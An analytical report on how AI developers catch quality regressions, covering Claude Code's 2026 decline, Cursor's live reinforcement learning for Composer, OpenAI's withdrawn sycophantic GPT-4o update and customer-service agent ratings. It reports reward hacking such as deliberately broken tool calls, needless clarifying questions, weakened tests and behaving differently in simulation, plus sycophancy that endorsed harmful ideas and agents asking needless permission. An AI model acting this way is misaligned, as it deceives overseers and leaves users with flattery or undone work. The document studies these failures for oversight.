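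A single report can also contain information that a count or a rating lacks. When a user wrote that Claude Code rushed its work even on high effort, Cherny asked for reports through the program's feedback command, to see whether there was a fault "or if it's within variance". Another user replied with the reference numbers of five sessions. Reports sent through that command also give Anthropic's engineers access to the conversation, which the company's privacy rules otherwise restrict. The mention of high effort was useful because the lower default could not explain poor work from people who had raised the setting themselves. The bug that discarded reasoning was still present at that time, but Anthropic does not say whether these reports helped find it. It credits users who sent feedback through the program or posted reproducible examples online.

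The most detailed complaint was an analysis of session logs, attributed to Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that the analysis covered 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls, and found that the agent had moved from reading files before making a change to editing straight away. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* adds that cases of the agent giving up early, avoiding responsibility or asking for needless permission rose from none in early March to about ten a day.

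Part of this analysis is open to doubt. Claude wrote the report from the logs. Cherny also objected that Claude Code had stopped showing the model's reasoning in February, so the lack of reasoning in the logs did not mean that the model had reasoned less. That objection doesn't apply to the counts of files read and edited. The decline in the logs begins in late February, before the first of Anthropic's three changes, so the post-mortem may not explain all of it.

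Few users could have done the same, because Claude Code deletes old logs by default. Most relied on memory. A frequent user's memory has one advantage over an average across users, because it compares the same person's work before and after the change. A programmer who works mainly in resumed sessions may complete 60 of them on each side of a change within weeks. By the calculation above, that is enough to notice a fall from 90% to 70% if the programmer sees the work fail. Failures in code are often easy to see, since a program crashes or a test fails. However, memory is less reliable than a record, and people who have read that the agent is getting worse may find more fault with it.

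New users have no such memory, and Anthropic was gaining them quickly. Nolan reported in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (2026) that the company's annualized revenue had more than tripled since the end of 2025, even though some users said they had cancelled. Anyone who judged quality by overall growth would have missed the decline.

Complaints like these are better at revealing changes than constant defects. Nolan cites tests by the security company Veracode in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. A programmer who compares this month with last month has no reason to notice a flaw that was there all along. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security company TrustedSec, warned that novices would not catch such flaws.

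Explicit ratings might have helped, but Anthropic was still adjusting its survey during the same weeks. According to the changelog, on 10 March it reduced how often the survey appeared in long sessions, and on 4 April it fixed a bug that let users submit ratings by accident. Either change could shift the average rating even if the agent stayed the same.

### What Anthropic promised to change

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, and to run them continuously on the servers its customers use. It also planned better tools for investigating users' reports. Less than six months later, users again noticed a decline before internal tests did. Testing the servers might not have helped, because the new faults were in Claude Code's settings, program and prompt.

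In April 2026, Anthropic said that more of its employees would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and measure the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the agent less capable would get a longer trial and a gradual release.

If Anthropic chooses at random which users get the new version first, a gradual release also works as an A/B test. But a fault that affects 5% of sessions would show in average ratings only after hundreds of thousands of sessions, so Anthropic would also have to examine groups such as resumed sessions separately.

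### The same fault with nobody watching

Meanwhile, Anthropic was making it easier to run Claude Code unattended. On 7 March it added a command that repeats a prompt at fixed intervals. In mid-April it introduced Routines, which Anthropic (2026) describes as cloud agents that start on a schedule, after an event on GitHub, or when another program calls them.

A session that repeats a prompt every two hours sits idle long enough between runs to have triggered the 26 March bug. The agent could then have lost its earlier reasoning on every turn, with no programmer there to notice it repeating itself. InfoQ quotes a user on a related problem, the use of a cheaper model for parts of a task. The user wrote that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but "silent until 3 tasks downstream" in automated work.

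In the earlier example, a fault added 100 complaints to the usual 400 a week. If 80% of the affected sessions run unattended and lead to no complaint, the fault adds only 20, which is within ordinary variation. Some users may complain later, when someone finds the damage, but by then they may not know which run or version caused it.

Some programmers have written programs to monitor their agents. One Hacker News user runs a second program beside each unsupervised agent to read the agent's reasoning and interrupt when certain phrases appear. The word "pragmatic", for instance, triggers an instruction to make the correct fix instead. This works only for warning signs the programmer already recognises, and only while the agent's reasoning is visible.

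## Cursor: training a coding agent on what its users do

Cursor is a code editor with a built-in agent, which runs on Composer, a language model the company trains. When Claude Code got worse, Anthropic's employees investigated the complaints and decided what to change. Cursor uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned high rewards. The company converts its users' behaviour into rewards and updates Composer from them several times a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the method.

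Most of Composer's training still takes place in simulated sessions, described in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor can reproduce a programmer's files and tools quite faithfully, but not the programmer's behavior. A second model can play the user, but its mistakes then become part of the training. Training on live use avoids this problem. However, Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, explains in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that it can't replace the simulated stage, because people won't use a bad model long enough to provide any feedback.

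### An earlier use on code completion

Cursor first trained on live use with Tab, a feature that predicts the programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is:

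0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when acceptance is less likely than that. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can then suggest edits elsewhere in the code.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main gain was fewer unwanted suggestions. Withholding a suggestion does little harm, because the programmer didn't ask for it and can keep typing, whereas an agent that does nothing has failed to do what its user asked.

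Meta and OpenAI have also trained chatbots on live feedback, Meta using hearts and OpenAI using thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion experiment with Continue, an open-source coding tool. The tool reports a rejection if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds. Someone who spends 12 seconds reading a long suggestion therefore counts as having rejected it. This could push the model towards short suggestions, as acceptance rate could at GitHub.

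### The five-hour cycle

Each training cycle for Composer starts with a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) that is already in use. The editor records how users respond to the model's work, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards, calculates how to adjust the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and produces a new checkpoint. The company then runs offline evaluations, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its engineers' sessions. If the new checkpoint shows no significant regression, Cursor releases it and starts collecting responses to it. The cycle takes about five hours.

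Cursor doesn't publish the full reward. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that the company looks for signs that the user was "happy or sad" with what the model produced. In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe two measures that Cursor uses in A/B tests, and the reward may draw on similar ones. The first, Keep Rate, is the share of the agent's proposed changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. For the second, a language model reads the user's replies and judges whether the user was satisfied. The user is probably satisfied if they move on to the next feature and dissatisfied if they paste in an error report.

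The responses need to come from the current model because of the formula behind the update, which the Tab team also used:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s, θ)]

J is the average reward, θ is the model's parameters, and π(a | s, θ) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s. R is the reward for that action, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change each parameter. The average, E, is over actions that the current model takes. If the current model asks a clarifying question in 10% of sessions, but the data come from an older version that asked in 50%, questions appear in the data five times too often. Cursor could give them a fifth of the weight, but an agent takes many actions in a session, and the corrections multiply. If the current model is 10% more likely to take each of 50 actions, the session gets a weight of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, and a few such sessions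 would dominate the update.

Training on old data can also push a change too far. If users of an earlier version wanted shorter answers, training on their data will keep rewarding shorter answers even after the answers have become too short. Only users' responses to the current model can show that they now want longer ones.

Cursor also needs large batches of data because each live request gets only one attempt, so a good result may just mean that the task was easy. In simulation, a developer can run 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task and compare them. Suppose that half of all live tasks are easy, with a 90% chance of success, and half are hard, with a 10% chance. The variance of success is 0.25, of which 0.16 comes from differences between tasks and 0.09 from differences between attempts at the same task. Averaging over more sessions reduces this noise, but halving it takes four times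 as many.

### What the A/B test measured

Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5 and reported three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

All three are improvements, but Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes, confidence intervals or starting rates. The starting rates affect how much data the test needed. If users previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up in 10% of sessions, and the reported drop is relative, the new rate is 9.69%. By the formula in the Claude Code section, detecting that difference takes about 142,000 sessions per version. Detecting the same relative drop from a starting rate of 30% takes about 37,000. Cursor could plausibly collect behavioural signals from that many sessions, so the results may well be statistically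 solid, but readers can't check without the missing figures.

Even a precise result wouldn't show that the code users kept was correct, because programmers keep faulty code when they don't notice the fault. They also delete good code when their plans change. Cursor describes a study in which acceptance depended partly on the user's threshold for applying generated code. Users accepted the agent's edits about 6% more often for each additional standard deviation in years of experience.

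The amount of code to review is also growing. According to Cursor's figures for 2026, AI edits per programmer have nearly tripled since the first week of January, and the median size of a pull request (a set of changes submitted for review) has more than doubled. If programmers check each edit less carefully as a result, more edits will persist even if their quality stays the same. An A/B test keeps this trend from favouring one version, but an edit that nobody examined still counts as a success. Zed, which makes a competing editor, warns that its own statistics on agents measure behaviour and response time, "not whether an agent actually helped".

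Persistence can also improve because the agent attempts less. Suppose it makes 100 edits, of which 80 are routine and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of the routine edits and half of the risky ones. The Keep Rate is 82%. If the agent stops making risky edits, the rate rises to 90%, but the number of edits kept falls from 82 to 72. Withholding five or six risky edits would raise the rate by about 2.28%, the increase measured in the A/B test. The published results don't show whether the number of edits changed.

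The three measures aren't independent either, since shorter waits may make users less likely to complain. Cursor may also have trained on persistence and follow-ups, which would make them weaker evidence, like the hearts on Meta's chatbot. Naman Jain (2026), in *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, says that the company looks for consistent movement across several measures. This helps when one measure is misleading, but less when they share a weakness. For example, a hidden bug affects neither persistence nor follow-ups until somebody finds it. One check would be to review or test a random sample of the edits that users kept.

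### Broken tool calls

An agent's tool call fails if it is in the wrong format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the negative reward for failing.

Training could encourage broken calls even though they never appeared in the training data, probably because the probabilities of a model's possible actions add up to one. On hard tasks, valid calls often end in failure, and each negative reward makes the model less likely to repeat them. The lost probability goes to other actions, including broken calls, which never receive a negative reward. On easy tasks, valid calls usually succeed and become more likely, so broken calls remain rare.

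Cursor fixed this by keeping these examples and treating the broken calls as negative. Before that, when it discarded an example, it also removed any sign of the user's dissatisfaction from the training data. The OpenHands ratings could be missing bad outcomes in a similar way.

Jackson and colleagues don't say how the problem was discovered. Cursor monitors tool errors separately from user feedback, and Heule and Katz describe alerts that go off when errors rise well above the usual level for a given tool and model. These alerts could detect a surge in broken calls even if no user complained, but they wouldn't show that the reward had caused it.

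### Questions instead of edits

Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Some of these questions are useful, because short requests can be ambiguous and users dislike unwanted changes. But because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, no matter how rarely Composer edited. Jackson and colleagues say the editing rate would have fallen steeply without intervention.

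Cursor doesn't specify the quirk, but a simple hypothetical reward would have the same effect. Suppose an edit earns 0 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user discards it, while a question always earns 0. Even an edit that the user is 95% likely to keep has an expected reward of −0.05, so the model does better by asking. If a kept edit earned +1 instead, the model would do better to edit whenever the user was more than 50% likely to keep it. A small penalty for each question would lower that threshold further. Cursor says only that it changed the reward function and that this stabilised the editing rate.

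The company caught this problem through monitoring, and its post includes a chart of the share of responses with edits over time. User feedback may have given little warning, because the user has nothing to undo when the agent makes no edit. When the agent asks a question instead, the user's answer may look like ordinary cooperation even if they're annoyed.

The offline evaluations before each release could also miss a gradual decline. A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 releases a week. If each release lowered the editing rate by 0.5%, the rate would fall by about 15% in a week, but a comparison with the previous checkpoint would show only a 0.5% drop each time. Comparing every checkpoint with the same older version would reveal the trend.

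Cursor also tested offline how Composer 2 handles ambiguous requests and whether it edits code when the user has only asked a question. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions other habits that emerged in simulated training, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments and using no tool except the terminal. The team watched for these habits and added rewards to counteract them as needed.

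### Whether users make reward hacking harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training creates more opportunities for reward hacking, because every step between the user's action and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacking is harder to sustain with real users, who want their work done and are less forgiving. In a simulation, a model that exploits the scoring gets a higher score. They also argue that if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition, and each attempted hack exposes a flaw that can be fixed.

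That argument holds only if the reward captures what users want, and reward hacking happens where it doesn't. In both of Cursor's examples, users probably got less help than they had asked for, but the reward didn't reflect this. Monitoring revealed the problem with the clarifying questions, and Cursor doesn't credit users with exposing the broken tool calls.

Users provide some protection when they notice the hack and their reaction affects the reward. Suppose a kept edit earns +1 and a discarded edit earns −1. An honest attempt to fix a bug succeeds with probability p, and the user always notices if it fails. A shortcut, such as weakening the test that exposes the bug, always looks successful at first, and the user discovers it with probability d. The expected rewards are 2p − 1 for the honest attempt and 1 − 2d for the shortcut, so training favours the shortcut whenever d is less than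 1 − p. For training to favour honest attempts, users must discover more than 5% of shortcuts if honest attempts succeed 95% of the time, and more than 60% if they succeed 40% of the time.

Programmers also have to discover such shortcuts quickly, because Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a programmer finds the weakened test a week later, Cursor may already have released more than 30 further checkpoints, each trained on data that counted such shortcuts as successes.

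Live training has the advantage of using real sessions, which removes the difference between simulated and real environments. Cassano says that models can sometimes tell the two apart and behave differently in simulation, using tricks that earn a higher reward.

But simulated training has safeguards too. Cursor's later report, *Introducing Composer 2.5*, describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. In one case, it recovered a deleted function's signature (its name and inputs) from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode (compiled code) to reconstruct a third-party software interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools. Live users might never have reported them, because a programmer who wants a lost feature back may be glad that the agent found the old signature.

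### Feedback on longer tasks

Cursor expects agents to work in the background for hours, with users returning only occasionally. Jackson and colleagues think that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete result instead of a single edit. This assumes that the user can assess that much work, which is doubtful for reasons given in the section on long tasks. The training cycle will also have to change. Cassano says that Cursor is trying to shorten it now but will eventually have to lengthen it again.

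Even a clear verdict on a long task doesn't identify which steps were good or bad. Cursor gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, receives an error, and goes on to make hundreds of valid calls. The mistake has almost no effect on the final reward, so the model learns little from it.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a training method that corrects individual steps. The method inserts a hint, such as a reminder of the available tools, just before a mistake and records how the hint changes the probabilities of the model's next words. It then trains the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint, for that step only. Cursor used this for coding style and communication as well as tool calls. The method doesn't depend on users noticing mistakes, but someone at Cursor must first decide what counts as one.

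## GPT-4o: an update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI A/B tested an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with or flattered users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Users in the test reacted well, whereas Cursor expects users to react badly when a model games its reward. The updated model praised poor ideas, endorsed people's doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Although people used ChatGPT mainly for conversation rather than for long tasks with tools, OpenAI chose between versions much as agent developers do.

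### Four kinds of review

By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each update, it tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one candidate model, which goes through four kinds of review. Offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced employees also talk to the model at length, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to catch problems that the other tests miss. Safety evaluations can block a release, but at the time they mainly covered misuse by malicious users and questions about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI runs an A/B test with a small number of users to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

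In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) use interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe the April review. Engineers made many candidate versions of the update and A/B tested the handful that scored best for intelligence and safety. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which employees came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, a measure that had become important at OpenAI. But the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and praised users extravagantly.

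OpenAI released HH anyway, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. Free users got that version first, and paying users got it on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

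The earlier version, called GG, dated from late March and was also too agreeable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already written that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying" (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025). OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. If GG was also the control in the A/B test, which seems likely, the test compared a very sycophantic model with a fairly sycophantic one. Comparing an update with the version it replaces can miss gradual drift, and the same could happen with Composer's editing rate.

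### How the changes combined

The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update also changed the model's memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

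Testing each change separately could miss this. Suppose the primary reward gives a flattering answer one point less than a frank one, and that adding the thumbs reward and making another change to the training each raise the flattering answer's score by 0.6 points. With either change alone, the flattering answer is still 0.4 points behind, so training discourages it. With both, it is 0.2 points ahead.

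OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or said publicly how much each change contributed. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the teams investigating HH attributed its problems to too much weight on conversations that users had liked.

### Why the A/B test could not settle the matter

The A/B test measured users' approval, which the update's flattery raised, so collecting more ratings would have made a misleading win more likely. Suppose that flattery alone raises the share of favourable ratings from 80% to 82%, and that the new version is otherwise no better than the old one. With 500 ratings per version, the new version has about a 12% chance of a statistically significant win. With 6,000 the chance is 80%, and with 50,000 it is close to 100%. A larger sample does not remove the two points that come from flattery, so it only makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion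 that the new version is better.

The other measures in the test had the same weakness. People may prefer a flattering answer when they see it beside a frank one, and they may return more often to a chatbot that admires them. Thumbs ratings were weaker evidence than usual because OpenAI had trained the model on them. HH also differed from the previous version in several ways, so users may have liked it partly for good reasons, and the totals could not show how much of their approval was due to flattery.

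OpenAI's first report, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), appeared on 29 April and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead. This would help if people tire of flattery. However, whether users come back each day is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and HH did better on that too.

OpenAI could still have used the A/B test to measure sycophancy directly. It could have taken a random sample of answers from each version and had people or an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) score them.

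### Testers against metrics

OpenAI made two mistakes. First, its release process did not include an evaluation of sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. Second, people who had used the model gave OpenAI a warning, but OpenAI released the update anyway because it had favourable figures.

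Accounts of the warning differ. In its second report, on 2 May, OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. If they are right, the people responsible for ChatGPT's tone had identified the fault, which makes the lack of a formal evaluation a weaker excuse.

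The blogger Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI's decision had some justification, since a few employees may have unusual tastes and a company that acted on every hunch would release very little. But the A/B result was poor evidence against this warning, because a sycophantic model would be expected to win. Suppose that 10% of candidates are seriously sycophantic, and that 90% of those win their A/B test, compared with 60% of the others. A win then raises the probability that a candidate is sycophantic from 10% to 14%. If testers object to 70% of sycophantic candidates and 10% of the others, an objection to a winning candidate raises it further, to 54%.

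The percentages are invented, but whenever flattery helps a version win, a win is slight evidence that the version flatters users. A developer could estimate how reliable its testers are by recording their objections and later checking which were right.

An evaluation for sycophancy would have caught HH, but it wouldn't catch a fault that nobody has thought of yet. Testers might notice such a fault, though they can't measure how common it is. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release on qualitative evidence alone, even when an A/B test looked good. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase for users who wanted to comment before release, and fuller release notes, since the April update had come with little explanation.

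### Experiments on sycophantic answers

OpenAI's A/B test can't show how much of HH's success came from flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) deliberately varied sycophancy. It first measured how common sycophancy was in eleven language models, using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post, the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

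They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people each imagined being the writer of such a post and read an AI answer that either approved or disapproved. In the other, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with one of two versions of GPT-4o. Afterwards both groups rated themselves and the AI. Compared with people who got the non-sycophantic version, those who got the sycophantic one differed as follows:

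| Average rating | Imagined dispute | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

People described the sycophantic AI as objective or fair about as often as the non-sycophantic one. In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues published a version of the study in *Science* that included a third experiment, with 801 people. They told some participants that the answer came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Sycophantic answers again made people surer they were right (by 43%) and less willing to make amends (by 21%), and the supposed source made no significant difference.

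The live experiment had no neutral version. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, so the difference in ratings combines a liking for approval with a dislike of condemnation. The conflicts were also ambiguous, and no outsider had judged them, so the disapproving chatbot may sometimes have been wrong and deserved its lower rating. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because other people had already judged the writer to be at fault.

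The effect on ratings was large for an A/B test. In the live experiment, the sycophantic chatbot's answers scored 0.46 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the published confidence interval implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A developer would need only about 150 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large. Two real versions of a product would probably differ much less than these chatbots.

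*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared a baseline AI with an "objective" version and two that were more sycophantic. Participants trusted the objective AI less than the baseline and were less satisfied with it, rating their satisfaction at 3.76 on average, compared with 4.41. Their ratings of the baseline and the two more sycophantic versions did not differ significantly. If ordinary users respond in the same way, a developer who adds flattery may see no change in ratings, while one who removes it would see a drop that looks like a regression. Ratings would then make sycophancy hard to reverse even if they did little to encourage it.

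People can recognise sycophancy when asked about it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. The average scores of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots were 2.32 standard deviations apart, a huge difference, though the researchers had designed the chatbots to differ. A thumbs-up shows only that the user liked the answer. A developer could occasionally ask users whether the model had agreed too readily, and might learn more from a few hundred replies than from many thousands of thumbs-ups.

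The harm may partly be the loss of a benefit. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), talking to the baseline chatbot moderated people's initial leanings, while talking to a more sycophantic one had no clear effect. Someone who talked only to the more sycophantic chatbot could enjoy the conversation without knowing that the baseline one might have moderated their leanings.

### What users revealed in public

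Users in the A/B test had liked HH, but other users exposed the fault within a weekend of its release. One asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". Another pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the model answered with lines such as "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas.

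So user feedback did reveal the fault, but through public posts rather than ratings. Some of these users were testing the model with ideas they knew to be bad, so they could recognise undeserved praise more easily than someone who sincerely proposes a poor idea. Publishing the answers also let people with no stake in the praise judge them. And it let users compare answers, which they can't do in an A/B test because each user sees only their own conversations. Someone whom ChatGPT calls a genius may believe it until they read that it has told many other people the same.

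Public complaints can also reveal a problem when favourable ratings outnumber them. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a tiny minority could produce thousands of examples. If 3% of users disliked the flattery and 5% liked it, the average rating would rise, but the 3% could still explain what was wrong and provide evidence.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of sycophancy. Some users complained that ChatGPT never gave them a reality check, and feared that constant validation would encourage people to cut off friends or family. Others lost confidence in their work when they realised the praise had been empty. About 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a loss of trust, and users reasoned that feedback from a model that validates everything is worthless. But some users found the validation helpful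 and compared it to therapy.

OpenAI had received an earlier warning. In March 2025, Altman and other executives got a surge of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to investigate. Because the emails praised ChatGPT, they would have counted in its favour as ratings, and only someone who read them could tell that something was wrong.

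Public exposure worked best against the most blatant flattery. GG remained the default after OpenAI withdrew HH, and no comparable backlash removed it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't prove that the chatbot was the cause. They were also too rare to affect an average, a problem that the section on Claude conversations discusses further.

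### After the withdrawal

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. While training the model, OpenAI scored its answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the sycophancy score on a fixed set of messages fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also examined a random sample of answers to real users and found that sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

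This measurement was missing in April, but the card gives only relative figures, not the share of live answers that were sycophantic. It also doesn't make clear whether the method that graded the live answers was independent of the one that supplied the reward. If it wasn't, GPT-5 may have learned to avoid only what the grader can detect. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, accepts that making sycophancy less blatant is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that training against it may teach a model to flatter people without their noticing. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found some users who thought ChatGPT had improved and others who thought its flattery was just harder to detect.

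Many users disliked it when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post, with 10,000 upvotes, by a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, Altman said OpenAI would bring the old model back. The company then responded to feedback by making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", adding phrases such as "Good question". In the announcement, which a user copied into the forum post *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. This time the company had a specific test to weigh against what users wanted, although outsiders couldn't check the result.

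Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo linked to his message set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to Telecinco's *OpenAI apaga ChatGPT 4-o, su modelo más polémico por ser 'complaciente'* (2026), but left it available to outside developers.

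Independent tests suggest that the newer models are better. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which relays reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*, says the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

OpenAI faced another conflict between tests when it prepared a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for ChatGPT in August 2026. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new model's answers complied with OpenAI's policies, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the previous default model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that tests with live users showed no increase in undesirable answers. The company released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Unlike in April 2025, the live tests measured the fault directly. But OpenAI had built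 the simulations around unusually difficult conversations, and a live sample may contain too few of those to reveal the same decline.

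## Customer-service agents: satisfied raters and failed tasks

Developers of customer-service agents commonly test them in simulated conversations, like OpenAI's about self-harm. One language model plays the customer in a conversation with the agent, and an LLM judge grades the result. The developer then releases whichever version gets the higher grade. This is a cheap substitute for live feedback, and it doesn't expose real customers to faulty versions. In *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), a simulated conversation cost between 2 and 17 cents, while one with a paid person cost more than $5.

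*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), a paper from Amazon, tested whether agents did what the customer wanted in the conversations that were rated highly. It found no such relationship for people's ratings. An LLM judge that could see the agent's actions did better, but it was unreliable when two agents were nearly equal.

### How the study measured success

The study used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents work for a fictional shop or airline. Each task gives a simulated customer a goal, such as changing an order, and gives the agent tools and company policies. At the end, a program checks whether the database contains what the benchmark specifies. In retail tasks, a language model also checks some of what the agent said, but that check changed the result in only 4.5% of cases.

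Bodhwani and colleagues ran 14 models from six providers at two temperatures (settings for how random the output is). After technical exclusions, they had 25 agent configurations and about 3,700 conversations, which averaged 31 messages and 8.6 tool calls.

Two kinds of LLM judge scored each conversation from 1 to 7. One played an operations supervisor. It received the full transcript, including the tool calls and the customer's goal, and was told to put policy compliance first and resolving the task second. The other played an ordinary shopper, received only the messages a customer would see, and scored how the conversation felt. A score of 5 or more counted as satisfactory. The satisfaction–success gap is the share of satisfactory conversations in which the task had failed.

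### The panel's ratings and the base rate

Three people also rated 150 of the conversations without knowing which agent was involved or whether it had succeeded. They found 40 conversations satisfactory, but the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). This is nearly the same as the failure rate in the whole sample, 86 of 150 (57.3%).

The size of the first figure depends mainly on how the researchers chose the sample. They stratified it, selecting conversations by domain and outcome instead of taking them as they came. If only 10% of the conversations had failed and the ratings were just as uninformative, about 10% of those rated satisfactory would have failed. A developer might then think the ratings were fairly reliable, although they would still not indicate whether the agent had succeeded.

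The conversations that the panel liked failed at the same rate as the rest. Of the other 110 conversations, 63 had failed, which is also 57.3%. In this sample, the panel's satisfaction was therefore no indication of whether the agent had done its job.

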